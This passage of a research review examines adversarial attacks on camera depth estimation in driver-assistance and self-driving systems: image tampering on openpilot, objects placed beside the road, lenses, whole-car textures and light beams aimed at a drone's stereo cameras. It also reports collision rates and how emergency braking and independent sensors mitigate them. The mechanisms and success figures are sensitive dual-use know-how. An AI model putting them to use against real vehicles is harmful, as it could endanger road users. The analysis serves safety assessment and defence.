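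Openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack. Ten of these were among the 20 runs in which the lead vehicle suddenly braked to a stop, so not every collision in that scenario can be attributed to the attack. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11.

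### Access to the camera feed or a printed pattern

Zhou's attack requires the attacker to control the images as they pass from the camera to the neural network. The researchers installed malicious code in openpilot, and suggest that an attacker could install it through a compromised software update or a device connected to the car's internal network. Such an attacker can read the estimated distance, wait for a dangerous moment and adjust the pattern in every frame.

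An attacker with that much access could also send false acceleration commands. Zhou and colleagues compared false commands with altered images when emergency braking was active and used the same camera as cruise control. False commands caused a collision in 20.3% of runs, and altered images did so in 82.6%. False commands leave the estimated distance correct, so emergency braking can still respond to it.

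A printed pattern requires no access to the car, but it can't change with the distance or the light, and the driver can see it. Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people an image of the kind of patch Guo's team had used, and 80% said they would take over the driving. None of them said so when they watched videos with the two faintest versions of the digital pattern. They were watching a screen in a parked car, so the figures are a rough guide to what drivers would notice on the road.

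The high collision rates therefore apply to attackers with digital access. Guo's team tested a physical design only in a simulator. Neither Zhou's team nor the two teams led by Chen printed a pattern and drove a car towards it.

Newer versions of openpilot also rely less on the lead vehicle's distance. According to comma.ai's release notes *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the standard "Chill" mode still controls speed with a conventional rule based on the lead vehicle, while "Experimental" mode uses a network trained to plan the car's motion directly. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), that network uses the predicted lead distance only as a fallback. An attack on Experimental mode would have to change the planned motion, which a pattern designed to lengthen the estimated distance might not do.

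## Does emergency braking still stop the car in time?

Emergency braking can still stop the car in time despite a large distance error if it starts early and the car ahead keeps its speed. But a wrong distance can keep the brakes from coming on at all. In simulations with openpilot, emergency braking prevented 19% of accidents when it used the same wrong distance as cruise control, and all accidents when a separate sensor gave it the correct distance.

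### A warning and three braking stages

Chen, Xiao and colleagues built an emergency braking system for their MetaDrive simulations, which the previous section introduced. It compares the time to collision with four thresholds. V is the car's own speed in metres per second.

| Stage | Starts when time to collision falls below | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.5 s + V / the driver's assumed deceleration | None |
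| First | V / 3.8 | 90% |
| Second | V / 5.8 | 95% |
| Full | V / 9.8 | 100% |

The 2.5 s in the first row is the driver's assumed reaction time. The other thresholds are stopping times. A car that brakes at 3.8 m/s² from speed V takes V / 3.8 seconds to stop. A deceleration of 9.8 m/s² is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

Suppose a car at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) is closing on another at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). The closing speed is 8.9 m/s and the first threshold is 22.4 / 3.8 = 5.9 s, so the first braking stage starts at 53 m. The second starts at 34 m and full braking at 20 m. The warning distance depends on the driver's deceleration, which Chen and colleagues don't state. With the 4.5 m/s² that Zhou and colleagues used in their cruise control study, the warning would come at 67 m.

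If the car ahead keeps its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is

a = v² / (2d)

where v is the closing speed and d the remaining gap. At 53 m this is only 0.8 m/s², which is gentle braking. The system has much more braking force available than it needs, and this margin can absorb a distance error.

### How much error the margin absorbs

Suppose the system overestimates every distance by the same number of metres but gets the closing speed right. With an error of 10 m, it reads 53 m when the car ahead is 43 m away, so the first stage starts 10 m late. The table shows the true gap at each stage and the deceleration needed from the first stage onwards. In the last column, the car ahead starts braking to a stop at 8 m/s² when the first stage begins.

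| Distance read too far by | First stage | Second stage | Full braking | Needed, steady car ahead | Needed, car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 53 m | 34 m | 20 m | 0.8 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 10 m | 43 m | 24 m | 10 m | 0.9 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 15 m | 38 m | 19 m | 5 m | 1.1 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| 38 m | 15 m | Never | Never | 2.7 m/s² | 9.7 m/s² |

If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the following car has enough room to brake even with a distance error of 38 m. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 5 m to match the lead car's speed, so it can tolerate an error of up to about 48 m.

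Much of this margin disappears if the car ahead brakes hard. That car travels another 11 m before it stops, so the car behind must stop within the gap plus 11 m. Braking at 8 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of 20 m, which reduces the tolerable error to 33 m. If its brakes take half a second to respond, the tolerable error falls to 43 m behind a car moving at a steady speed and 21 m behind one that brakes hard.

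Underestimating the closing speed also reduces the margin. If the system underestimates it by a quarter, as in the earlier calculation from Cheng and colleagues' results, the first stage starts at an estimated distance of 39 m instead of 53 m, and the tolerable distance error behind a steady car falls from 48 m to 34 m. If an attack multiplies every distance by the same factor and the system calculates closing speed from those distances, the timing does not change.

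These margins all depend on braking very early. A production system may well wait longer, since applying 90% of the braking force when a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² is enough would alarm the driver and endanger the traffic behind. If the system used only the last stage, it could still avoid a collision with a distance error of about 15 m, provided the car ahead kept a steady speed. If the car ahead braked hard, the following car would need to decelerate at 7.9 m/s² even with the correct distance, which leaves almost no room for error.

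### What happened in the openpilot simulations

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the car travelled at 50 mph and started 60 or 230 m behind the lead vehicle. In the six scenarios, the lead vehicle:

- holds 30 mph
- speeds up from 30 to 40 mph
- slows from 40 to 30 mph
- brakes suddenly from 30 mph to a stop
- holds 30 mph while another car cuts in
- changes lane, leaving a second vehicle ahead at 30 mph

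Each set of protections had 120 runs, ten for each combination of scenario and starting distance. Every run used the distance errors given in the previous section, which rise from 10 m at long range to 38 m at ranges under 20 m. In the table of results, "wrong distance" means that emergency braking received the same altered distance as cruise control.

| Protection | Hit the lead vehicle | Left the lane or hit a vehicle beside it | Accidents prevented |
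|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Emergency braking, wrong distance | 80.8% | 0% | 19.2% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Driver | 51.2% | 0.8% | 40.0% |
| Driver and command limits | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking, wrong distance | 49.2% | 0% | 50.8% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking, independent sensor | 0% | 0% | 100% |

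The percentages in the row for the driver alone don't add up to 100%. The 51.2% is probably a misprint for 59.2%, which is 71 of the 120 runs and would bring the total to 100%.

Emergency braking prevented every accident when it used an independent sensor, including those in the sudden-stop scenario, where openpilot crashed in half the runs even without an attack. When it used the wrong distance, it eliminated the accidents at the side of the car but reduced collisions with the lead vehicle only from 99 runs to 97.

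The calculation above suggests that a 10 m error should have been harmless at 43 m, but there were still 97 collisions. Emergency braking came on in 19.2% of the runs and prevented 19.2% of the accidents. It therefore seems that braking worked whenever it came on and that the collisions happened in the runs where it did not come on.

This probably happened because cruise control slowed the car a little, but not enough. With these errors, the estimated distance never falls below 35 m. Behind a vehicle traveling at 30 mph, the first braking stage can start at an estimated 35 m only if the closing speed is at least 6.6 m/s (15 mph). Once cruise control has brought the closing speed below that, the car can keep closing the gap until it hits the lead vehicle, without the calculated time to collision ever becoming short enough to trigger the brakes.

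Tests on slippery roads fit this explanation, because friction makes little difference in a run where the brakes never come on. Chen and colleagues repeated the runs in which the driver, command limits and emergency braking were all active and the distance was wrong. When they reduced road friction by 75%, the share of accidents prevented fell only from 50.8% to 43.3%.

The team also tried a neural network that took over the accelerator and steering when its own commands differed too much from openpilot's. Even with correct sensor data, the network prevented only 32.5% of accidents. The car rarely hit the lead vehicle, but in 65.8% of runs it left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

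### How independent the sensor has to be

The 100% result assumes that emergency braking uses a distance measurement the attack can't affect. Zhou and colleagues looked up ten car models that openpilot supports and found that seven use camera and radar together for emergency braking, so their braking is only partly independent of the camera.

Zhou and colleagues' own simulations gave a much worse result, with 48.7% of runs ending in a collision even when emergency braking had its own camera. They attribute this to the gradual attack, which delayed braking until too little time was left. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their published thresholds, which start the first stage when the time to collision falls to V / 2.8, or 9.6 s at 60 mph. In some runs, the lead vehicle started 75 m away at 35 mph, only 6.7 s from a collision, so a system with the correct distance should have braked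 at once. Perhaps the simulated camera could not detect the vehicle from that far away.

In earlier tests without an attack, the braking system prevented every collision in 100 repetitions of each of five scenarios. But the car's speed in those tests was at most 58 km/h, while the attack runs started at 97 km/h.

In a test with a real Lexus and a dummy car, the emergency braking system warned the driver only 1.5 to 2.2 s before impact. A driver who needs 2.5 s to react would not have braked before the collision. The dummy's plastic frame probably reflects radar much more weakly than a real car, which may have contributed to the late warning.

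### What the driver and command limits add

In Chen and colleagues' study, the simulated driver starts emergency braking 2.5 s after a collision warning. The driver reacts the same way if the car accelerates unexpectedly, drives more than 10% over the speed limit or comes within a car's length of the vehicle ahead, or if another vehicle cuts in. Chen and colleagues varied the reaction time with no other protection active.

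| Reaction time | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 53.3% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 41.7% |

A driver who reacted within 2 s prevented more accidents than a slower one, but reacting even faster did not prevent any more. So in nearly half the runs, the driver probably had no reason to brake until it was too late.

The wrong distance can also suppress the collision warning, since the warning uses the same time to collision as the brakes. When the driver, command limits and emergency braking were all active, the simulated driver braked in 93.3% of runs with the independent sensor but only 42.5% with the wrong distance. A human driver watching the road might notice the shrinking gap earlier, but the simulation's fixed rules don't allow for this.

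Chen and colleagues did not test openpilot's command limits in isolation. When they corrupted only the distance, adding the limits to driver intervention raised the share of accidents prevented from 40% to 45%, a difference of six runs that could be chance. When they also corrupted the steering, adding the limits reduced the share from 69.2% to 38.3%. They attribute the poor results in those runs to emergency braking, which overrides the driver, but the 38.3% comes from runs without emergency braking.

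The limits would matter more when traffic stops suddenly. At 3.5 m/s², the hardest braking they allow, openpilot needs an 11 m gap to slow to the speed of the 30 mph car in the earlier example, but it needs 71 m to stop completely from 50 mph. If an obstacle appears suddenly at a shorter distance, emergency braking or the driver has to intervene.

### Nobody printed a patch for these tests

Chen and colleagues added the errors directly to the network's output, so their experiment shows how the car responds to a given error but not whether a printed pattern could cause that error.

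The error sizes come from Zhou and colleagues' digital attack, but match it only loosely. Within 20 m, the added 38 m is about twice Zhou's average of 18.65 m, which had a standard deviation of about 7 m. Between 40 and 60 m, the added 10 m is smaller than Zhou's average.

The large error at close range may have determined the outcome. With an error of 18.65 m, the estimated distance would be 26 m, openpilot's usual following distance, when the true gap was about 7 m. Openpilot might then have followed dangerously close instead of colliding.

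A printed patch would also have to work from far enough away. In the 50 mph example, the first two braking stages would start before the car came within the 20 m range of Guo and colleagues' truck patch. The patch would be more dangerous if the car was already following closely when traffic slowed.

### When the obstacle seems too near

If the system underestimates the distance, every stage starts early. In the 50 mph example, a 15 m underestimate makes the first stage start at 68 m instead of 53 m. But if two cars are travelling at the same speed, a constant underestimate does not trigger the brakes, because the closing speed is zero.

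An underestimate that grows is more dangerous because it makes the car ahead appear to be getting closer. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m apart, and the estimated distance shrinks by 8 m within a second. The system calculates a closing speed of 8 m/s and a time to collision of 32 / 8 = 4.0 s. Because this is below the second threshold of 4.3 s, the system applies 95% of the braking force, although the gap has not changed. In He and colleagues' night-time test, a scratched lens shifted the estimated distance to an SUV by a similar amount, about 7 m, though that SUV really was approaching.

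The danger to the car behind depends on how long the false braking lasts. If a car at 70 mph brakes to a stop and the driver behind brakes equally hard after 2.5 s, the second car needs a gap of at least 78 m. If the first car loses only 20 mph over two seconds and then holds its speed, a gap of 18 m is enough, assuming the driver behind brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay.

Chen and colleagues did not test distance estimates that were too short, but they found that openpilot braked sharply without any attack, slowing from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s in 4.7 s as it approached a slower car. They warn that such braking could cause rear-end collisions in dense traffic.

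### Official records of false braking

Cars also brake for no visible reason when they are not under attack. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated this in Tesla and Honda cars, and neither investigation's records attribute the braking to an attacker.

The Tesla case concerned cars that slowed unexpectedly while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was active. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened the investigation and lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The closing record, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, again with no crashes. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road and that they pressed the accelerator to override the braking. They often described sunshine and shadows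 on the road.

Some of Tesla's data matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That makes wrong camera distances a plausible cause, but the record doesn't establish the cause. After software updates in early 2022, incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

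The Honda case concerns emergency braking itself, in a system that uses radar as well as a camera. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* says that NHTSA stepped up its investigation in April 2024. The agency had received 1,294 complaints about Accord and CR-V models, and reports from all sources linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the possible defect. The case shows that adding radar doesn't rule out false braking. It doesn't show that Honda's system is more dangerous than Tesla's, because complaints don't give a crash rate.

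NHTSA does not seem to have published a record closing the Honda case. On 24 July 2026, Honda announced a software update for 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs, which are fewer model years than the investigation covers. Blank (2026), in *Product Update*, told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) said the update was meant to improve the driver's experience by changing when and how much the system slows the car.

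## What have tests of the whole driving system shown?

In simulators, three attacks on camera depth estimates have made cars run by complete driving systems crash. The attacks used ordinary objects placed beside the road, a lens in front of the camera, or a printed texture covering a car. The results show that a wrong depth estimate can affect braking, but each test left out or replaced some of the steps between the estimate and the brakes, and none of the three papers gives its number of runs.

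### What a closed-loop test adds

Most of the depth errors in earlier sections were measured on still images or recorded drives, where the network's output doesn't affect the car's path. In a closed-loop test, the system controls the car, so its decisions change the next image. If the system brakes late, for example, the next images show the obstacle from closer range. The attack may be stronger or weaker at that distance, and the detector gets another chance to find the obstacle.

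In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) studied false stop signs, not depth, but their results show that an attack can fool a network without making the car stop. In the CARLA simulator, they dressed pedestrians in T-shirts with a pattern that networks tend to mistake for a stop sign. As the car approached one standing pedestrian, its driving software reported a stop sign 18 times on average and a pedestrian only 3.5 times. This would count as a successful attack in a test of the network alone, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and walked alongside the car, the pattern stayed in view for longer, and the car stopped in five of ten runs.

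Those five stops are weak evidence that the pattern itself made the car stop, because it also stopped in three of ten runs when the T-shirts showed an ordinary red flower, and in one when they were plain. The zeros are more informative, because they show that a driving system can ignore many wrong outputs from its network.

Tsai and colleagues found something similar with their small test car. When a patch covered 30% or 60% of a stop sign, the detector still found the sign occasionally, which was enough for the car to brake in time. When the patch covered 90% or more, the car always braked too late or not at all. In their main test, the car stopped correctly at all 30 signs without a patch and at 5 of 30 with one. When they added a LiDAR check that triggered a correction of the camera's distance estimate, the car stopped correctly at 24 of 30 patched signs.

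### What these tests simplify

Simulators usually render camera images without the glare, dirt and printing errors that would affect an attack on a road. They can also pause while the driving software runs. In the closed-loop tests of *AD²* (2026), which attacked driving systems through their cameras, the CARLA simulator advanced in steps of 0.05 s and waited for the driving system to respond before each one, so slow processing did not delay the simulated car's response. On a road, a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 4 m while its software spent 0.2 s processing an image.

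Researchers also choose the test scenes. If they place the attacked car directly ahead at a distance where the attack works well, the collision rate applies to that situation and not to driving in general.

The most important simplification in these tests is often that researchers replace a module. In the openpilot simulations, for example, they added the error directly to the estimated distance.

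### Ordinary objects beside the road

In π-Jack, an attack by Zheng and colleagues, the attacker places an everyday object such as a ladder, a flag or a rubbish bin elsewhere in the scene instead of putting a pattern on the target. A search program tries different positions and angles for the object and keeps the combination that most changes the target's estimated depth. The attacker needs to see the network's depth maps but doesn't need to know how the network works.

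The researchers added such objects digitally to 500 KITTI scenes, which caused a mean depth error of 14.75 m. The median error was 19.68 m for trees and 11.18 m for vehicles. They then placed real objects in 200 scenes on test sites and closed roads, where the mean error was 10.14 m. These are absolute errors. The search looks for the largest change in either direction, so the attacker can't choose in advance whether the target will seem nearer or farther.

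The effect also depends on the car's distance from the object. With the object 5 to 20 m from the camera, the median error was about 20 m, but at 40 m it could be as low as 3 m. A car driving at 20 m/s goes from 20 m away to 5 m away in 0.75 s, so a fixed object would have its full effect only briefly.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the attack also affects object detection, using MonoCon, a direct 3D detector. The table shows MonoCon's average precision on vehicles at three overlap thresholds.

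| Overlap required | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.04% | 20.3% |
| 0.6 | 85.63% | 5.33% |
| 0.7 | 72.38% | 0% |

The attack clearly affects a detector that produces no depth map. In one example, a rubbish bin shifted a distant vehicle's box by about 5 m, much too far to meet any of these overlap thresholds. But the scores without the attack are surprisingly high. Comparable detectors in the tests described earlier scored 12 to 17% on KITTI's moderately difficult cars at the 0.7 threshold, so Zheng and colleagues probably used easier scenes or measured overlap differently. This makes the size of the drop hard to compare with other studies.

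Depth error was also a poor predictor of the damage to vehicle detection. Roadblocks caused the smallest median depth error of the nine object types, at 4.21 m, yet they were among the three most harmful to detection. The researchers suggest this is because roadblocks resemble vehicles and stand in similar places. The depth figures also cover trees and buildings, which a vehicle detector ignores.

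For the full driving test, they used Autoware in the simulator AWSIM, with a map of Tokyo's West Shinjuku district and 30 other road users. Autoware detected objects with BEVDet, a bird's-eye-view detector that relies on estimated depth. The attack had these results:

| Event | Without traffic | With traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Improper lane change | 63.4% | – |
| Abrupt braking | 55.0% | – |
| Collision | 23.9% | 42.4% |

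None of these events happened without the attack. The first two percentages add up to more than 100%, so some runs must have had both an improper lane change and sudden braking. Many of these mistakes did not end in a crash. In at least 39.5% of the runs without traffic, the car made an improper lane change but did not collide with anything.

The direction of the error affects the outcome, as two examples show. In one, a rubbish bin changed the apparent position of a distant truck, and the car changed lanes to avoid it. In the other, a ladder made a distant building seem to block the road, so the car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. An attacker could therefore cause a crash by making a harmless object seem to be in the way, without hiding anything.

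The rates of these events stayed about the same at speeds up to 35 m/s and fell slightly above that. They also fell when the object spent less than 100 ms in the part of the image that influences the target's depth. This suggests that the attack doesn't need much time, a surprising contrast with the stop-sign tests. Perhaps Autoware reacts quickly to an obstacle that seems close but needs repeated detections to stop for a sign.

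The simulation is good evidence that a camera attack can affect a complete driving system, but it has several gaps. Zheng and colleagues report no depth errors from the simulator, and the 14.75 m figure comes from different images and networks. They compared the attack with normal drives instead of drives past the same objects in ordinary positions, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the careful placement. BEVDet was also one of the less robust detectors in the comparisons described earlier, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

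Retraining the depth network helped only a little. The better of two methods reduced the mean error on Monodepth2 by 2.42 m, to 12.33 m. The researchers trained on only 100 attacked scenes, which probably covered few of the possible objects and positions.

### A lens in front of the camera

For the lens attack described earlier, Zhou and colleagues give equations that predict the change in distance. With a concave lens and an object several metres away, these simplify to

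apparent distance ≈ true distance × (1 + (b − c) / F)

where b is the gap between the two lenses, c is the camera's focal length and F is the focal length of the added lens, ignoring its minus sign. With F = 20 cm, b = 12 cm and c = 2.6 cm, every object should seem 47% farther away. As an earlier section explained, a constant factor like this leaves the time to collision correct if the system calculates speed from the same distances.

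The real measurements did not follow this rule closely. The researchers photographed a car from 6, 9 and 12 m, with an iPhone and with a camera on the roof of a Chevrolet Bolt. They then used Monodepth2 to estimate the distance to the photographed car. The table shows the results for the lens setting in the example, which has the largest predicted effect of the settings they tested.

| True distance | Predicted with lens | iPhone, no lens | iPhone, lens | Roof camera, no lens | Roof camera, lens |
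|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 8.8 m | 6.9 m | 6.9 m | 6.5 m | 5.1 m |
| 9 m | 13.2 m | 9.9 m | 13.6 m | 8.6 m | 10.6 m |
| 12 m | 17.6 m | 12.7 m | 16.7 m | 11.7 m | 12.3 m |

On the iPhone, the lens made the car seem about a third farther away at 9 and 12 m but made no difference at 6 m. On the roof camera, it made the car seem nearer at 6 m. When the car's actual distance fell from 12 to 6 m, the iPhone's estimate fell by 9.8 m, so a system that calculated closing speed from these estimates would overestimate it by about 64%. It might then brake slightly early instead of late. But these are separate images from one lens setting, and some of the variation is probably noise.

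The paper's main figure for the concave lens is an average error rate of 11.48%. This measures how far the estimates were from the *predicted* distance, not how much the lens changed distances, so a low value means that the attack worked as planned.

In the real tests, a convex lens often didn't make objects seem nearer, although it should have. With a 50 cm lens placed 4 cm from the roof camera, a car at 12 m should have appeared at 10.5 m, but the estimate was 14.9 m, compared with 11.7 m without a lens. The convex lens also blurred the car, sometimes so badly that the image detector YOLOv8 could not find it. The average gap between predicted and measured distance was 29.84%, even after the researchers left out the cases where detection failed.

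In their digital tests, making a car seem nearer appeared much easier than making it seem farther away, but with real lenses it was harder. The results differed because the digital tests resized part of the image without adding blur. Enlarging that part threefold reduced one car's estimated distance from 24.7 m to 11.4 m, while shrinking it to 60% of its size increased another's only from 14.0 m to 14.8 m. The pinhole relation predicts 23.3 m for the shrunken car.

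No car acted on any of these estimates. For a driving test, Zhou and colleagues used a simulated Tesla Model 3 in the CARLA simulator. They changed the values behind a simulated lens in the simulator's true depth map, without running a depth network, and passed the result to the planning and control software.

Without the lens, the car stopped behind a fire truck. When the altered depth map put the truck farther away, the car braked too late and hit it. The paper presents this as an example and gives neither a crash rate nor the size of the depth change. It also describes how a convex lens could cause false braking and a rear-end collision, but reports no simulation of that case. The CARLA test therefore adds little to the stopping-distance calculations in the previous section. It is still uncertain whether a lens can produce a large and steady error in a real depth network, because the measurements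 above are mixed.

### A car that blends into its background

The highest collision rates come from a November 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who attacked stereo depth with the whole-car texture described earlier. They compared it with two earlier attack patterns on five stereo networks and measured how often a car controlled by Baidu's Apollo hit the attacked vehicle.

The table gives the range over the five networks. A pixel stands out if its estimated depth differs from that of the nearby background by more than a set threshold.

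| Appearance of the car | Car's pixels with altered depth | Car's pixels that stand out | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1–9% | 57–79% | 0% |
| Random texture | 2–5% | 58–79% | 0% |
| Earlier pattern from 2021 | 8–18% | 44–61% | 4–17% |
| Earlier pattern from 2024 | 9–15% | 41–50% | 7–15% |
| Whole-car texture | 55–60% | 6–8% | 62–76% |

Apollo coped with most errors that affected a small part of the car, but it usually crashed when the depth of more than half the car was wrong. This fits the earlier calculations, in which systems that take the median depth inside a rectangle fail once more than half the pixels are wrong. Zhao and colleagues don't say how their system turned the depth map into an obstacle, so the match could be a coincidence.

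However, the amount of altered depth may not be the main cause. Among the ten combinations of an earlier pattern and a network, altering more pixels did not lead to more collisions. For example, the 2021 pattern altered 17.6% of the pixels on PSMNet and caused a collision rate of 4%, but it altered only 7.7% on CREStereo and caused a rate of 17%.

The share of pixels that still stood out is a better guide to the collision rate, which was 12 to 17% in the six combinations where that share was below 48% and 4 to 9% in the other four. This suggests that an error is most dangerous when it removes the visible boundary between the car and its surroundings, because the system then has no separate object to avoid.

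Zhao and colleagues also describe individual runs. With normal paint on the vehicle ahead, Apollo slowed down and changed lanes about 10 m behind it. With the texture, Apollo kept its speed and stayed in its lane until it hit the vehicle.

The comparison favours the new texture in one respect. The earlier patterns were flat patches, designed by shifting the same patch between the left and right images. On a 3D car's curved surface, the two cameras see the patch from slightly different angles, which weakens its effect. The low collision rates therefore don't show that every small patch is harmless.

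The researchers chose scenes they call representative and combined the perception results with other detections before passing them to Apollo's planner. They don't name the sensors involved. The rates also apply only to stereo depth. A single-camera network relies on different cues, so the same texture might not blend a car into the background.

The researchers tested a printed version only on a 1:30 scale model, using two iPhones as the stereo cameras. In every condition they report, at most 9.5% of the model's pixels stood out, close to the simulated result. No vehicle drove towards the model. A second texture, which makes a car seem nearer, changed the depth maps of all five networks, but the paper gives no collision or braking results for it.

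### False obstacles in front of a drone

An attacker can also create a false obstacle. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *DoubleStar*, did this by shining two lights at a stereo camera from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day.

Stereo depth comes from disparity, the difference between an object's positions in the left and right images. If the two cameras are b metres apart, an object at distance z has a disparity of fb / z. Now suppose that two lights stand d metres apart at that distance, and that the software mistakes the light in the left image for the other light in the right image. The disparity becomes f(b + d) / z, and the calculated distance is

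false distance = z × b / (b + d)

With cameras 12 cm apart, lights 1 m apart and 4 m away create a false obstacle at 0.43 m (4 × 0.12 / 1.12). Other arrangements of the beams, or reflections inside the camera lenses, can create false obstacles farther away. On a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a consumer drone, they appeared 0.5 to 16 m away.

In flight, the lights made the drone detect a false obstacle 1 m away when they were 7 m away. The drone stopped, although the pilot was still pushing the throttle forward. In another flight mode, in which the drone steers around obstacles, the attackers made it drift off course and shake from side to side. These flights are stronger evidence than any of the three car simulations, because a physical attack on the cameras changed how a real vehicle moved.

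The conditions favoured the attack, though. The drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground. According to *DoubleStar*, greater speed or height makes the lights harder to aim, and the attack can fail when the surroundings are brighter than 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight is more than ten times brighter. The researchers repeated each light pattern three times when measuring its range, but reported no success rate for the flights.

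A drone can usually stop safely in mid-air, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The attack has not been shown to work on a car, and the researchers expect that LiDAR could defeat it. However, a second source of depth didn't always help. The false obstacle remained in every test on a stereo camera that also projects an infrared pattern to measure depth, probably because the bright lights washed out the pattern.

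### Position errors in a 2026 test

Nobody seems to have published a closed-loop test of a physical attack on single-camera depth in 2026. The closest comparison, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), involves cars that share LiDAR data. An attacker sends false data that shifts another vehicle's apparent position, and a car in CARLA responds to the result at every frame.

When the shift moved a vehicle into the car's path, the car braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads. It slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second. When the shift moved a stopped vehicle out of the path, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. The time to collision when it braked fell from 2.6 s to below 1.5 s. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 s left.

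These errors shift a vehicle's detected position sideways and don't involve cameras. They are relevant because the system still detects the vehicle but gets its position wrong, as with many depth errors in direct 3D detectors. Such an error can change braking even though the vehicle is detected, but in six of the ten late-braking tests the car still braked in time.

### The tests side by side

The table compares the tests that involved a wrong distance or position. "Not given" means the paper doesn't report the figure for the driving test itself.

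| Attack | Error | Driving system | Other sensors | Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects beside the road | Not given (14.75 m in edited photos) | Autoware in AWSIM | Not given | Collisions in 23.9% of runs without traffic, 42.4% with traffic | Not given |
| Concave lens | Written into the true depth map, size not given | Planning and control in CARLA | Not given | Crash into a fire truck | Not given |
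| Whole-car texture | Depth altered on 55–60% of the car | Apollo, stereo cameras | Combined with other detections, sensors not named | Collisions in 62–76% of runs | Not given |
| Lights aimed at a drone | False obstacles at 0.5–16 m | Real DJI drone, stereo cameras | Not given | Stopping, drifting and shaking | Not given |
| False positions in shared data | Vehicle shifted into or out of the lane | LiDAR-based system in CARLA | LiDAR | False braking on 9 of 12 roads, late braking in 4 of 10 cases | 22 |

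The missing run counts matter because results from only a few runs have a wide margin of error. For a result of 4 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Zhao and colleagues' gap between 4–17% and 62–76% is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and appears on all five networks, but chance could easily explain the difference between 62% on one network and 76% on another.

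The depth errors are just as hard to compare. One study reports the error in metres on edited photographs, another reports the share of altered pixels, and the lens study gives no depth error for its simulated crash. None of the three car studies recorded the estimated distance, the closing speed and the braking command over the same approach. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether a crash happened because the system lost the obstacle, misplaced it or misjudged its speed.
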